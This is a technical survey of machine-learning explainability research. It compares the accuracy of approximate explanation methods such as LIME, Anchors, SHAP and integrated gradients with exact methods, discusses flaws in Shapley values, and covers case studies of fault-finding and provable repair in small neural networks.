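Exact methods are too slow for many models. On a small model, researchers can measure a faster method's error by running it and an exact method on the same inputs and comparing the results. Three of the comparisons described here date from 2019, so their figures apply to the tools and models of that time.

### Rules checked against every possible input

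Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested LIME and Anchors on boosted trees. A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many small decision trees and predicts the class with the highest total. Their smallest example sorts animals into seven classes with one tree per class, each testing a single feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with four conditions, including that the animal gives no milk and has no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

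This model is small enough to work out by hand how often the rule fails. Two of the rule's conditions concern hair and teeth, which the model does not use. The model does use five yes-or-no features that the rule does not mention: feathers, six legs, a backbone, a tail and venom. When the rule's conditions hold, the model predicts "reptile" for only three of the 32 combinations of these features. Ignatiev and colleagues computed an exact explanation with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Under these conditions the reptile score is at least −0.0445 and every other score is at most −0.0537, so the model predicts "reptile" whether or not the animal is venomous.

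The main experiment used models with 50 trees per class, trained on five datasets about people. LIME and Anchors each explained the prediction for every distinct record, and a solver then searched for any input that met the explanation's conditions but got a different prediction. An explanation was called optimistic if the solver found such an input, pessimistic if it found none but at least one condition was unnecessary, and realistic otherwise. The table labels these categories "wrong", "redundant" and "correct".

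| Dataset | Records | LIME: wrong / redundant / correct | Anchors: wrong / redundant / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 5,579 | 61.3% / 7.9% / 30.8% | 80.5% / 1.6% / 17.9% |
| Loans (Lending) | 4,414 | 24.0% / 0.4% / 75.6% | 3.0% / 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Reoffending (Recidivism) | 3,696 | 94.1% / 4.6% / 1.3% | 99.4% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 778 | 71.9% / 20.6% / 7.5% | 84.4% / 1.7% / 13.9% |
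| Credit risk (German) | 1,000 | 85.3% / 14.6% / 0.1% | 99.7% / 0.2% / 0.1% |

In these figures, an explanation counts as wrong if it has a single counterexample anywhere in the input space. An Anchors rule only needs to hold with a probability of at least 95%, so it can meet its own threshold and still count as wrong. LIME produces feature weights rather than rules, so Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of an exact explanation to set how many features it selected, then checked whether the values of those features guaranteed the prediction. The LIME figures therefore show how often its top features fail to guarantee the prediction, not whether its weights are accurate.

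Many of the wrong rules were too short. On the credit data, Anchors used 2.2 features on average, while the shortest correct explanations averaged 6.3. On the loan data, where Anchors did well, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4. One or two features apparently determine most of that model's decisions, so a short rule is unlikely to be wrong.

Correcting the rules was usually quick. On four of the datasets, checking a rule and repairing a wrong one each took less than half a second on average, about as long as running LIME. On the credit data, a repair took 8.3 seconds. For simpler models, an exact method can be faster than an approximate one. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) reports that its exact method was up to 286 times as fast as Anchors on classifiers that use a single weighted sum.

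### How often a wrong rule fails

A rule that fails on one input in a million is much less of a problem than one that fails on a third of them. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues) therefore measures how often Anchors' rules hold. It uses binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, so that a logical formula can describe the whole network. A program estimates how many inputs satisfy the rule and how many of those get the predicted class. The rule's precision is the second number divided by the first.

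They computed rules for 300 randomly chosen inputs from each of three datasets. Anchors reported a precision above 0.99 on average. The count gave lower values, by the following average amounts:

| Dataset | Gap over all inputs | Gap over nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending (Recidivism) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the income data, the rules thus held for only about 65% of the nearby inputs they covered, where "nearby" inputs are those that satisfy the rule and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features. The counting program is approximate, and it guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, with 80% confidence. However, Narodytska and colleagues cite tests in which the actual error was about 4%, far too small to account for a gap of 0.34.

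A rule's precision depends on which inputs one counts, so the gap does not prove that Anchors sampled badly. The rule from the first section, that the example network accepts every x between 0.36 and 0.78, is right for 97% of the inputs it covers if they are spread evenly. If nine out of ten covered applicants had an x above 0.77, it would be wrong for at least nine out of ten. Anchors estimates precision on its own perturbed inputs, while the count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, so both figures can be right for their own set of inputs. But someone who is told only that a rule has a precision of 0.99 can't tell which inputs the figure refers to, and may apply the rule to others.

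### Counterexamples that may never occur

Both experiments treat every combination of feature values as a possible input, but many never occur. The income data has 12 features. If each had only four possible values, there would be about 17 million combinations, and the 5,579 distinct records would make up 0.03% of them. Some of the other combinations describe people who could exist but are not in the data, and some are impossible, such as a husband who has never married. In the animal example, a quarter of the 32 combinations have both feathers and six legs, which no real animal has. A rule that fails only on these combinations may still be good enough for someone who works with real animals.

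The share of wrong explanations in the first table is therefore an upper limit on the share that fail for realistic inputs, and the true figure could be much lower. It is unlikely to be zero, since the toad is a real record in the animal data. The comparison over nearby inputs is of limited help because nearby inputs are not always realistic. For example, changing only the marital status in a husband's record gives a very similar record of an impossible person. Realistic inputs can also be far apart, since two real people can differ in every feature.

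Counting the rules that fail for at least one real record that the explanation method has not seen would give a simple lower limit. One could also rerun the solver with the constraints on realistic inputs mentioned earlier, although constraints that are too strict would hide real failures.

The importance of an unrealistic counterexample depends on the explanation's purpose. An exception that applies to nobody is irrelevant to a customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan. An engineer may care about inputs that have never occurred, because a broken sensor or a data-entry mistake can produce combinations that a working system would not. A rule that holds on all past data but fails on such inputs would give the engineer false reassurance.

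The models were also small. The binarized networks had about 25 units per layer and were only 63% accurate on the reoffending data. The results may differ for larger models, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Today's verifiers can compute exact explanations for networks with thousands of units. Checking a finished rule takes one solver query, whereas computing an exact explanation usually takes many, so researchers could probably repeat the 2019 test on much larger models.

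### Errors in integrated gradients

The difficulty about unrealistic rules does not arise in the same form for integrated gradients, because the method defines a definite target value for each feature. The images between the baseline and the input may look unnatural, but the definition includes them. People usually approximate the target values using the slope at evenly spaced points, and commonly add points until the scores sum to roughly the change in output from baseline to input.

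Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to check this procedure on three networks that classify small colour photographs, with a black image as the baseline. The approximate scores had average relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45%. A total that looks right is a poor reason to stop, because errors in different features can cancel. If two features have true scores of 0.5 each and the approximation gives 0.7 and 0.3, the total is still 1, although each score is off by 40%.

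Using more points removes most of the error. To get within 5% of the exact scores, the usual rule needed an average of 137, 150 and 269 points for the three networks, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The exact calculation needs one slope for each linear piece along the line, or between about 2,600 and 14,100 slopes. For these networks, a well-chosen approximation is therefore nearly as good as the exact method and takes far less computation. Finding out how many points are enough requires exact values for at least some images, so Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend using ExactLine on a set of test images first and approximating after that.

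They also recommend the trapezoidal rule, which includes the slopes at both ends of the line and weights each of them half as much as a point in between. It reached the 5% target with 92, 92 and 223 points on average. For individual images, it typically needed 20% to 40% fewer points than the usual rule, but for some it was less accurate. This can happen in the example network, where the exact score of x between baseline 0 and input 1 is −0.6.

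| Steps | Usual rule | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| 8 | −0.625 | −0.8125 |

With four steps, the trapezoidal rule is much closer than the usual rule. With eight, the usual rule is closer, and the trapezoidal rule is less accurate than it was with four. The slope jumps at 0.3 and 0.6, so the result depends on where the points fall relative to the jumps. To avoid counting approximations that were close only by chance, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the approximation to stay within 5% of the exact scores with up to five additional points.

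They also tested explanations that use only the slope at the input. They drew a line from each image to a slightly altered copy that the network classified differently, and compared the slope at the original image with the slopes of all the pieces along the line. The average difference was more than 250%. The linear piece at an image can thus be exact there and still approximate the network very poorly at an image that looks almost the same. The test is close to a worst case, because the alterations were designed to change the classification. For normally trained photograph classifiers, lines in these directions typically crossed 1.8 times as many pieces as lines of the same length in random directions.

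### Explaining the same input 200 times

Methods that draw random samples can give different scores each time they explain the same input. To measure this variation, Dethise and Canini explained one input 200 times with their own method, with LIME and with SHAP. They then computed the squared distance between each run's scores and the average scores for that method. Their own method's scores did not vary because it uses no random sampling.

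The reported "error" measures the instability of the scores across runs, not their accuracy. A method that gave every feature a score of zero on every run would have zero error. So would the straight line from the first section, because repeating the fit always gives the same wrong slope of −0.5.

The error of an approximation method combines the scatter of its estimates around their average with the gap between that average and the correct value. Suppose three runs estimate the slope at x = 0.5 as −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, while the true slope is 2. The estimates' average squared distance from their mean is about 0.007, and the squared distance from that mean to the true slope is 6.25. Dethise and Canini's test would measure only the 0.007. Averaging many runs reduces the scatter but not the gap.

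The gap is hard to measure for LIME and SHAP because they are not designed to estimate the slope at the input. A difference between their scores and Dethise and Canini's weights could therefore come from poor sampling or from a different target. Instability is a problem whatever the target. If two runs on the same input rank the features differently, at least one ranking is wrong by the method's own standard, and a person who sees only one run would not know.

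Dethise and Canini also compared maps of a feature's importance across a two-dimensional region. They measured how long their exact method took to produce the map, then let LIME and SHAP explain as many randomly chosen points as they could in the same time. The comparison is visual and gives no error rate. They acknowledge that a simple network favours their method, while a complex one gives LIME and SHAP time to cover the region well.

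People can also build models whose sampled explanations are misleading, which Dethise and Canini give as a further reason to explain continuous regions exactly.

### Exact scores that rank the wrong feature first

More computation removes sampling error, but even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature first, as Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature example showed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four binary features. The output is 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, like a warning light that comes on when the system is armed (x₁ = 0) and exactly one of three sensors has tripped.

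Suppose the system is armed and no sensor has tripped, so all four features are 0 and the light is off. The three sensor readings alone guarantee that the light is off, because it stays off when no sensor has tripped, whether or not the system is armed. So x₁ is irrelevant in the logical sense introduced earlier, and the other three features are relevant.

The Shapley values nevertheless rank x₁ first. With all 16 inputs equally likely, the average output is 3/16. Learning that the system is armed doubles the expected output to 3/8, because the light can come on only when the system is armed. Learning x₁ changes nothing if we already know that no sensor has tripped. Averaged over all orders, x₁ gets a score of about 0.17, and each sensor gets about −0.12. The four scores and the base value of 3/16 add up to 0, the correct output, so the calculation is correct. A technician who started with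 the largest score would still inspect the arming switch, which has nothing to do with why the light is off.

Marques-Silva and Huang then examined every function of four such features except the two constant ones, which leaves 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each. They report how many functions show a given problem for at least one input. Their counts also give the share of all function–input pairs affected, which is much lower for most problems. "Outranks" and "largest" in the table refer to the size of a score regardless of its sign.

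| Problem | Share of functions | Share of function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

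The warning light belongs in the last row, so it is a rare case. A single explanation of a randomly chosen function has about a one in ten chance of containing a wrongly ordered pair. That figure may not apply to trained models, because the count weights every function equally and most of these functions follow no simple pattern. The problem also occurs with more than four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with arbitrarily many variables, and names the distribution of such functions as a subject for further research.

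The signs of the scores distinguish x₁, which has a positive score, from the sensors, which have negative ones. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, so a reader who wants to know what kept the light off should look only at the negative scores, which all belong to relevant features. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the scores because x₁ plays no part in either setting the output to 0 or changing it. They are right about what guarantees the output, but a careful reader of this example can still rely on the signs. The signs don't help where both scores have the same sign, which happens in about 1% of the function–input pairs, or when a reader ranks features by the size of their scores alone.

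A deeper disagreement is over what "influence" means. Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier advocates of Shapley values, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. In the example, x₁ has no influence at the current sensor readings, but it decides the output when exactly one sensor has tripped. A zero score is guaranteed only for features that make no difference for any input. The mathematics is sound, but a reader who thinks the guarantee covers features that make no difference only for the input at hand will be misled. Like Létoffé and colleagues' example, this is a reason not to use the scores to find out what guarantees a decision, but it does not establish Marques-Silva and Huang's verdict that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed".

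SHAP users may also face sampling error. Marques-Silva and Huang say that their earlier experiments, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), suggest little to no correlation between exact Shapley values and the SHAP tool's scores. Such a comparison is fair only if both calculations average over the same inputs. The 2023 paper was also their first to show that exact values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones.

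The same difficulty affects the weights of an exact linear explanation. Rocha Filho and colleagues describe a classifier with two features between 0 and 1, which predicts the positive class when −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05 is above zero. Both features have a range of width 1, so Dethise and Canini's scaled weights would be −0.8 and 2, and x₂ would rank first. But for the input x₁ = 0.0526 and x₂ = 0.3, the value of x₁ alone guarantees the positive class, because the sum would be about 0.008 even if x₂ fell to 0. The value of x₂ alone does not guarantee it, because raising x₁ to 1 would bring the sum down to −0.15. A reader can easily work this out from the full formula, but with only the ranking would wrongly pick x₂ as the feature that guarantees the prediction.

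## Case studies of finding and repairing faults in small networks

A network's average score on test data can hide rare errors. KAUST's *Interpretation, Verification and Privacy Techniques for Improving the Trustworthiness of Neural Networks*, a summary of Arnaud Dethise's doctoral thesis, gives this as a reason to look inside trained networks. With an exact map, researchers can determine whether a strange behaviour occurs in the mapped region, but a case study alone can't show that the map was needed to find the behaviour or that the behaviour is harmful. Researchers would have to try another method on the same network to show the first, and measure the behaviour's effects in use to show the second. In most of the cases below, the researchers inspected maps they had drawn themselves, and nobody independently confirmed a fault.

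### The bitrate that Pensieve skips

Pensieve chooses the quality of a streamed video, one short chunk at a time. Its 25 inputs are the last bitrate it chose, eight recent measurements each of throughput and latency, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and the size of the next chunk at each of six bitrates. It has one output for each bitrate: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (Kbps). Training rewarded high quality and penalised pauses and changes in quality.

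Dethise and Canini mapped the bitrates the network chooses as the buffer and throughput vary, with the other 23 inputs fixed at their averages in the dataset. The map has areas for 300, 750 and 1,850 Kbps. As an engineer would hope, a fuller buffer or a faster connection never lowers the bitrate. But the network goes straight from 750 to 1,850 Kbps, without choosing 1,200 at any point between the two areas.

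Both findings cover every point of the slice but no input that differs in any of the other 23 features. The slice may also be unrealistic. The last bitrate can take only six values, and its average is probably not one of them. Throughput and download time depend on each other, so changing one while fixing the other gives combinations that a real connection would rarely produce.

The gap was already known. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, trained a decision tree to imitate Pensieve and noticed that the network rarely chose 1,200 or 2,850 Kbps. They credit an earlier report with the same observation. Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, had also found anomalous behaviour in a learned bitrate controller by systematically exploring its inputs.

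To measure the harm, Meng and colleagues simulated a steady 3,000 Kbps connection, which leaves about 2,850 Kbps for the video. The best policy is to choose 2,850 every time, and three conventional algorithms settled on it. Pensieve chose 2,850 only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300, which made viewing worse. Meng and colleagues suspect that once the network had found four bitrates that earned good rewards, the training method kept reinforcing those four and the network abandoned the other two.

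They also acted on the finding by retraining the decision tree on data in which each missing bitrate made up about 1% of the examples. They did not change the network. The new tree's quality score averaged about 1% higher than Pensieve's, a gain they consider significant for a large video provider.

An approximate surrogate was enough to find this fault, and counting the network's choices would have been too. The exact map also proves that, on one slice, the network never chooses 1,200 anywhere between the two areas. Meng and colleagues' counts show that the network "rarely" chooses 1,200, which suggests that it does so for some inputs elsewhere.

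Their tree also suggests that the slice may leave out the feature most informative to an engineer, which can easily happen with a two-dimensional map. Dethise and Canini call buffer and throughput the two most important features, but the tree's first two levels sort inputs by the last bitrate, which the slice holds fixed. When Meng and colleagues connected that input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network, the quality score rose by 5.1% on average.

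### A network trained on a known function

Nobody has a complete description of what Pensieve ought to do, but the right answer is known for a network that Dethise and Canini trained on a function they defined themselves. The function takes five features, each between 0 and 1, and the network has two layers of 32 units.

| x₁ | x₂ | Value of the function | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | absolute value of cos(π(x₁ + x₃)) | x₁, x₃ |
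| 0.5 or more | below 0.5 | (e^(x₂x₄) − 1)/(e − 1) | x₂, x₄ |
| below 0.5 | 0.5 or more | x₅ | x₅ |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | (x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/3 | x₂, x₃, x₄ |

Dethise and Canini mapped x₁ and x₂ over their full ranges, with the other three features held at 0.5, and ranked the features by weight in each linear piece. If the network had learned the function perfectly, the features the function uses in a quadrant would rank above those it ignores. This was mostly the case, but in several subregions an ignored feature outranked a used one. Dethise and Canini say such errors are to be expected without specialised training methods, and that finding them is critical for improving or retraining the model. They don't report retraining this network.

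Some of these errors may be trivial. In the quadrant where the function uses x₂ and x₄, its slope in x₄ on this slice is x₂·e^(x₂/2)/(e − 1), which is zero at x₂ = 0. Near that edge, x₄ matters barely more than an ignored feature, so a tiny inaccuracy in the network can reverse their ranks. But in the quadrant where the function equals x₅, its slope is 1 in x₅ and 0 in every other feature, so a wrong rank in the middle of that quadrant would mean the network had learned something quite different.

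At the borders between quadrants, the function can jump. For example, at x₁ = 0.1 it goes from about 0.31 to 0.5 as x₂ passes 0.5. A ReLU network is continuous, so it has to approximate the jump with a steep slope, and x₂ rightly gets a large weight there even though neither formula uses it. Dethise and Canini point out that x₁ and x₂ matter near the borders for this reason. A map of ranks alone doesn't separate harmless reversals from serious ones, so an engineer would also have to look at the weights, which the exact explanation supplies.

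### Choosing features by their exact weights

Dethise and Canini also used exact weights to decide which features they could drop from a model. They ranked the features by the volume-weighted averages described earlier and trained new networks on the highest-ranking ones. They tried three cutoffs, keeping either the top half of the features, those with at least 10% of the largest weight, or those with at least 50% of it.

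| Data and measure | Features | Test data | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, accuracy | 24 (all) | 0.740 | 0.706 |
| | 12 | 0.684 | 0.816 |
| | 1 | 0.680 | 0.706 |
| Wine quality, squared error | 11 (all) | 0.437 | 0.268 |
| | 6 | 0.500 | 0.290 |
| | 5 | 0.487 | 0.388 |
| | 1 | 0.635 | 0.606 |

Dethise and Canini conclude that the method identifies the features responsible for much of the models' performance. The credit results only weakly support this. In that dataset 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a model that approves everyone is right 70% of the time. The network with one feature may approve everyone, and the network with 12 features is barely better on test data. Its training accuracy of 0.816 suggests that it memorised examples.

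The wine results are better. Dropping six of the 11 features raised the squared error by only 11%. The network with six features did worse on test data than the one with five, although it fitted the training data more closely. The sixth feature may have contributed to overfitting, or the difference may be due to chance.

The comparison included no other method, so we don't know whether five features chosen by correlation, or even at random, would have done as well. The method could also drop a feature that improves a wine in half of the region and makes it worse in the other half, because positive and negative weights cancel in the averages.

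### Unexpected turns in a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu system advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its networks take five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and return one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Engineers want to know where the advice changes, for example how close an intruder has to be before the network recommends a sharp turn. In the past, they usually tested a finite set of positions and coloured each one by its advisory.

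Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine, which finds every linear piece along a line, to a head-on approach. On a stretch where the advice was otherwise "weak left", they found a pocket of "strong left" that did not appear in their sampled plot of the same line. Using a grid of many such lines, they found more such pockets and a sizeable region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

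This study at least had a control method, since Sotoudeh and Thakur plotted samples alongside the exact lines. But they chose the sampling density themselves, and a denser plot would also have revealed the pockets. If a pocket fills 1% of a line, 101 evenly spaced samples are certain to hit it. Their point is that an engineer who doesn't know about the pocket doesn't know how many samples to take.

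The researchers called the behaviours potentially dangerous but did not simulate flights to see whether any led to a near miss. A weak turn towards a distant intruder might be harmless if the next advisory corrects it. They did not repair the network in that study, but they returned to ACAS Xu two years later with a method for doing so.

### A voltage controller with two linear pieces

In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith convert a controller network trained by trial and error into an equivalent decision tree, using a solver to leave out branches that no permitted input can reach. The tree covers the whole permitted input range, unlike one grown only along the paths of training examples. To survey this range when it has many dimensions, they draw a graph with a node for each linear piece and a line between neighbouring pieces,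 thicker where the control behaviour changes more abruptly.

Logemann and Veith first tried this on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley. The controller sees the car's position and speed and sets the force. The graph shows which pieces the car passes through on its way up, including a very steep one, but they report no fault.

The second controller sets the output of a solar installation in a simulated power grid. It receives the voltages at ten points in the grid, called buses, and is meant to keep them close to the nominal voltage. It chooses the active power, which does useful work, and the reactive power, which helps regulate voltage. The network has only two linear pieces, and nearly all the simulated data fell into one of them. Two formulas with ten weights each therefore describe almost everything the controller does, apart from a fixed conversion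 of its outputs into settings.

Logemann and Veith conclude from the weights that the controller has learned where it is in the grid. In the formula for reactive power, the largest weight is for bus 5, where they say the solar installation is. This is weak evidence. Bus 5 has a weight of 0.019, only slightly more than the 0.018 of buses 2 and 11. All the voltages rise and fall together, so little in training would have favoured one bus over another. One of their plots also labels the installation as being on bus 4, which has a weight of −0.010.

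The same weights suggest that the controller may have learned little more than a constant setting. The weights for reactive power add up to only 0.030, because the positive and negative ones largely cancel. If every voltage rises by 8% of its nominal value, about the range in the paper's plot, the network's raw output changes by only 0.0024. For active power the sum is about 0.003, which is zero within rounding error. Over the two days plotted, both settings vary by only about 1% or less. Anyone with the exact formula can check this by adding up ten numbers, whereas a ranking of the buses would hide it.

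### Turning a requirement into a few constraints

None of these maps led to a change in the network it described. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how to use knowledge of the linear pieces to make such a change and prove that the change works.

Suppose an engineer decides that the example network, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.1, should give a score of at least 0.1 to every x from 0.4 to 0.9. This range contains infinitely many inputs, but the engineer only needs to check 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The range contains parts of only two linear pieces, which meet at 0.6, and a straight line over an interval is always lowest at one of the ends. The scores at the three points are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.4, so only the last is too low. With more features, the engineer would check the corners of each polytope, because a linear function's value anywhere in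 a polytope is a weighted average of its values at the corners.

Let p and q be the changes to the output weights 2 and −5, and r the change to the constant −0.1. The requirement then becomes three inequalities:

- at x = 0.4: 0.1 + 0.1p + r ≥ 0.1;
- at x = 0.6: 0.5 + 0.3p + r ≥ 0.1;
- at x = 0.9: −0.4 + 0.6p + 0.3q + r ≥ 0.1.

A standard linear programming solver finds the solution with the smallest total change, r = 0.5 with p and q at zero, which raises every score by 0.5. The network now meets the requirement, but the smallest change to the weights can still change behaviour a lot. Here, the network also accepts every x up to 0.35, all of which it used to reject.

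The engineer can prevent this by including in the requirement the behaviour that should be preserved. If the scores at 0 and 0.3 must stay at −0.1 or below, the smallest repair is p = 5/6, and acceptance begins at about 0.335 instead of 0.35. In their experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise included some inputs that the network already handled correctly.

Repairing an earlier layer is harder, because its weights determine where the pieces begin and end. If the threshold of 0.6 moves to 0.7, the bend moves with it, and the list of corners is out of date. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which units are on, and the other computes the output. They change only one layer of the second copy, so the pieces stay where they are and the output at each corner depends linearly on the changes. The linear program then either finds the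 smallest repair of that layer or proves that none exists.

Letting the second copy use 0.7 while the unit still switches on at 0.6 is enough to repair the example. The last piece becomes −3x + 2.8, which equals 0.1 at x = 0.9, and nothing below 0.6 changes. However, the score now jumps from 0.5 to 1 at x = 0.6, so neighbouring inputs can get noticeably different outputs. An ordinary ReLU network can't have such a jump, so the repaired system is a slightly different kind of model.

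### What the repairs fixed and what they broke

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a digit classifier that correctly classified 96.5% of clear images but only about 20% of foggy ones. They drew 100 lines, each from a clear digit to its foggy version, and required the correct answer at every point along them. This came to 16,024 corner points. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the classifier by continuing its ordinary training on samples from the same lines. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on images outside the repair set.

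| Method | Loss on clear digits | Gain on foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| Repair of layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

Both repairs are guaranteed to be correct on all 100 lines, which fine-tuning cannot guarantee. On other foggy digits, even the better repair reached only 65.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning with the lower learning rate did considerably better there and lost little accuracy on clear digits. With the higher rate it did a lot of damage, and in one run with fewer lines the network did little better than guessing. The advantage of provable repair here is that the result doesn't depend on finding good training settings.

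The method can also repair a finite list of inputs, in which case the network needn't be piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to correct an image classifier on all 752 photographs in a set chosen for being hard. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 or more after fine-tuning. The 5.3 figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the seven layers they managed to repair, and they picked that layer by its result on the same ordinary photographs.

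Katz and colleagues had used a verifier to show that one of the ACAS Xu networks breaks a safety rule that requires the advisory to be one of two options. The rule covers a five-dimensional region, but Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces of a network this size only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. A linear program cannot express "one or the other", so at each corner they required whichever of the two options the original network preferred. Only changing the last layer could satisfy all of these constraints, and that repair took 21 seconds.

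The repaired network provably follows the rule on all ten slices. A test outside the slices used 5,466 other violations and an equal number of inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The repair fixed 5,176 of the violations and broke none of the correct cases. The network still breaks the rule on the remaining 290 inputs, so the repair does not hold across the full region.

Fine-tuning fixed all but 216 of the 5,466 violations but broke 650 correct cases. A more cautious version, applied to one of the last two layers, fixed all the violations and broke fewer than 1% of the correct cases. However, both versions did worse than the original network on the samples they were supposed to repair. The original got 3 of these wrong, ordinary fine-tuning got 181 wrong, and the cautious version got between 10 and 50 wrong.

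### Later work on repair

Researchers have since tried to remove some of these restrictions. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) cites several other repair methods, including *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, which, judging by its title, repairs a network without changing its architecture.

Repair is also difficult because it needs a specification of what the network should do, and often nobody has written one. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers specifications from the pattern of active units. A repair method called NNrepair uses them to define correct behavior, adds constraints for the repair, and passes these to a standard solver. But a specification inferred from a faulty network may describe the fault as intended behavior, so someone who knows the application should still read it.

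Engineers may also want to change as few weights as possible, so that earlier safety checks remain useful. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a requirement. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, which also contains the problem of finding a smallest sufficient explanation. The paper conjectures that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program avoids this difficulty because it minimises the size of the change in one layer and doesn't limit the number of weights that change.

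According to the same paper, current repair tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding can undo a repair that only just meets its requirement. In the example network, the repair p = 5/6 gives a score of exactly 0.1 at x = 0.9. Rounded to 0.83, it gives 0.098, which is too low. The engineer therefore has to check the corners again after rounding, or require a small safety margin from the start.

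## Studies of how people debug and trust with explanations

Most of the researchers in the previous section read explanations they had produced themselves. To find out whether explanations help anyone else, researchers have to test them on other people. Some experiments measure how well people understand a model, others whether they notice its faults, and others how much they trust it. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

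### Understanding a model

Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. They recommended up to eight songs to each of 17 people with no background in computer science. The recommender found the 15 listeners most similar to the participant and picked artists those listeners played. A set of 100 decision trees then voted on which songs by these artists the participant would like. Participants received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it.

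| Group | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Certainty shown | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | sample of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | one tree trained to imitate them | 10 | yes | no |
| High soundness, low completeness | sample of the real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low soundness, high completeness | imitation with a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

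Soundness is close to exactness, but completeness in this experiment means how many parts of the recommender the sheets described, not how many inputs they covered. No group learned what the recommender would do with every possible song, and even the high-soundness sheets showed only four of the 100 trees.

Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness, while the group with high soundness and low completeness had some of the worst. Participants in the two high-completeness groups mentioned song features correctly 5.5 times and incorrectly 4.6 times on average, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 times in the other two groups. High soundness was associated with more confusion. Participants who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty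 or asked for more details 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for the others. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding.

The groups had only four or five people each, so this result is tentative. The score may also favour fuller explanations automatically. Only the high-completeness groups received the overview of how the system chose artists, so it is not surprising that they described that step better. The experiment did not test whether a better understanding helped anyone correct the recommender.

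Another of its results is more relevant to completeness in the sense of covering everything. All groups received a full list of the song features that the recommender could use. Yet every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list several times before asking whether the computer took lyrics into account. People can conclude that a feature missing from a complete list plays no role only if they know that the list is complete. Explanations should therefore include a sentence stating what they cover.

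The coefficients of a linear model are complete and exact, because they determine the output for every input. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing them helps. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its rounded predictions for ordinary apartments were the same either way, so only the presentation differed.

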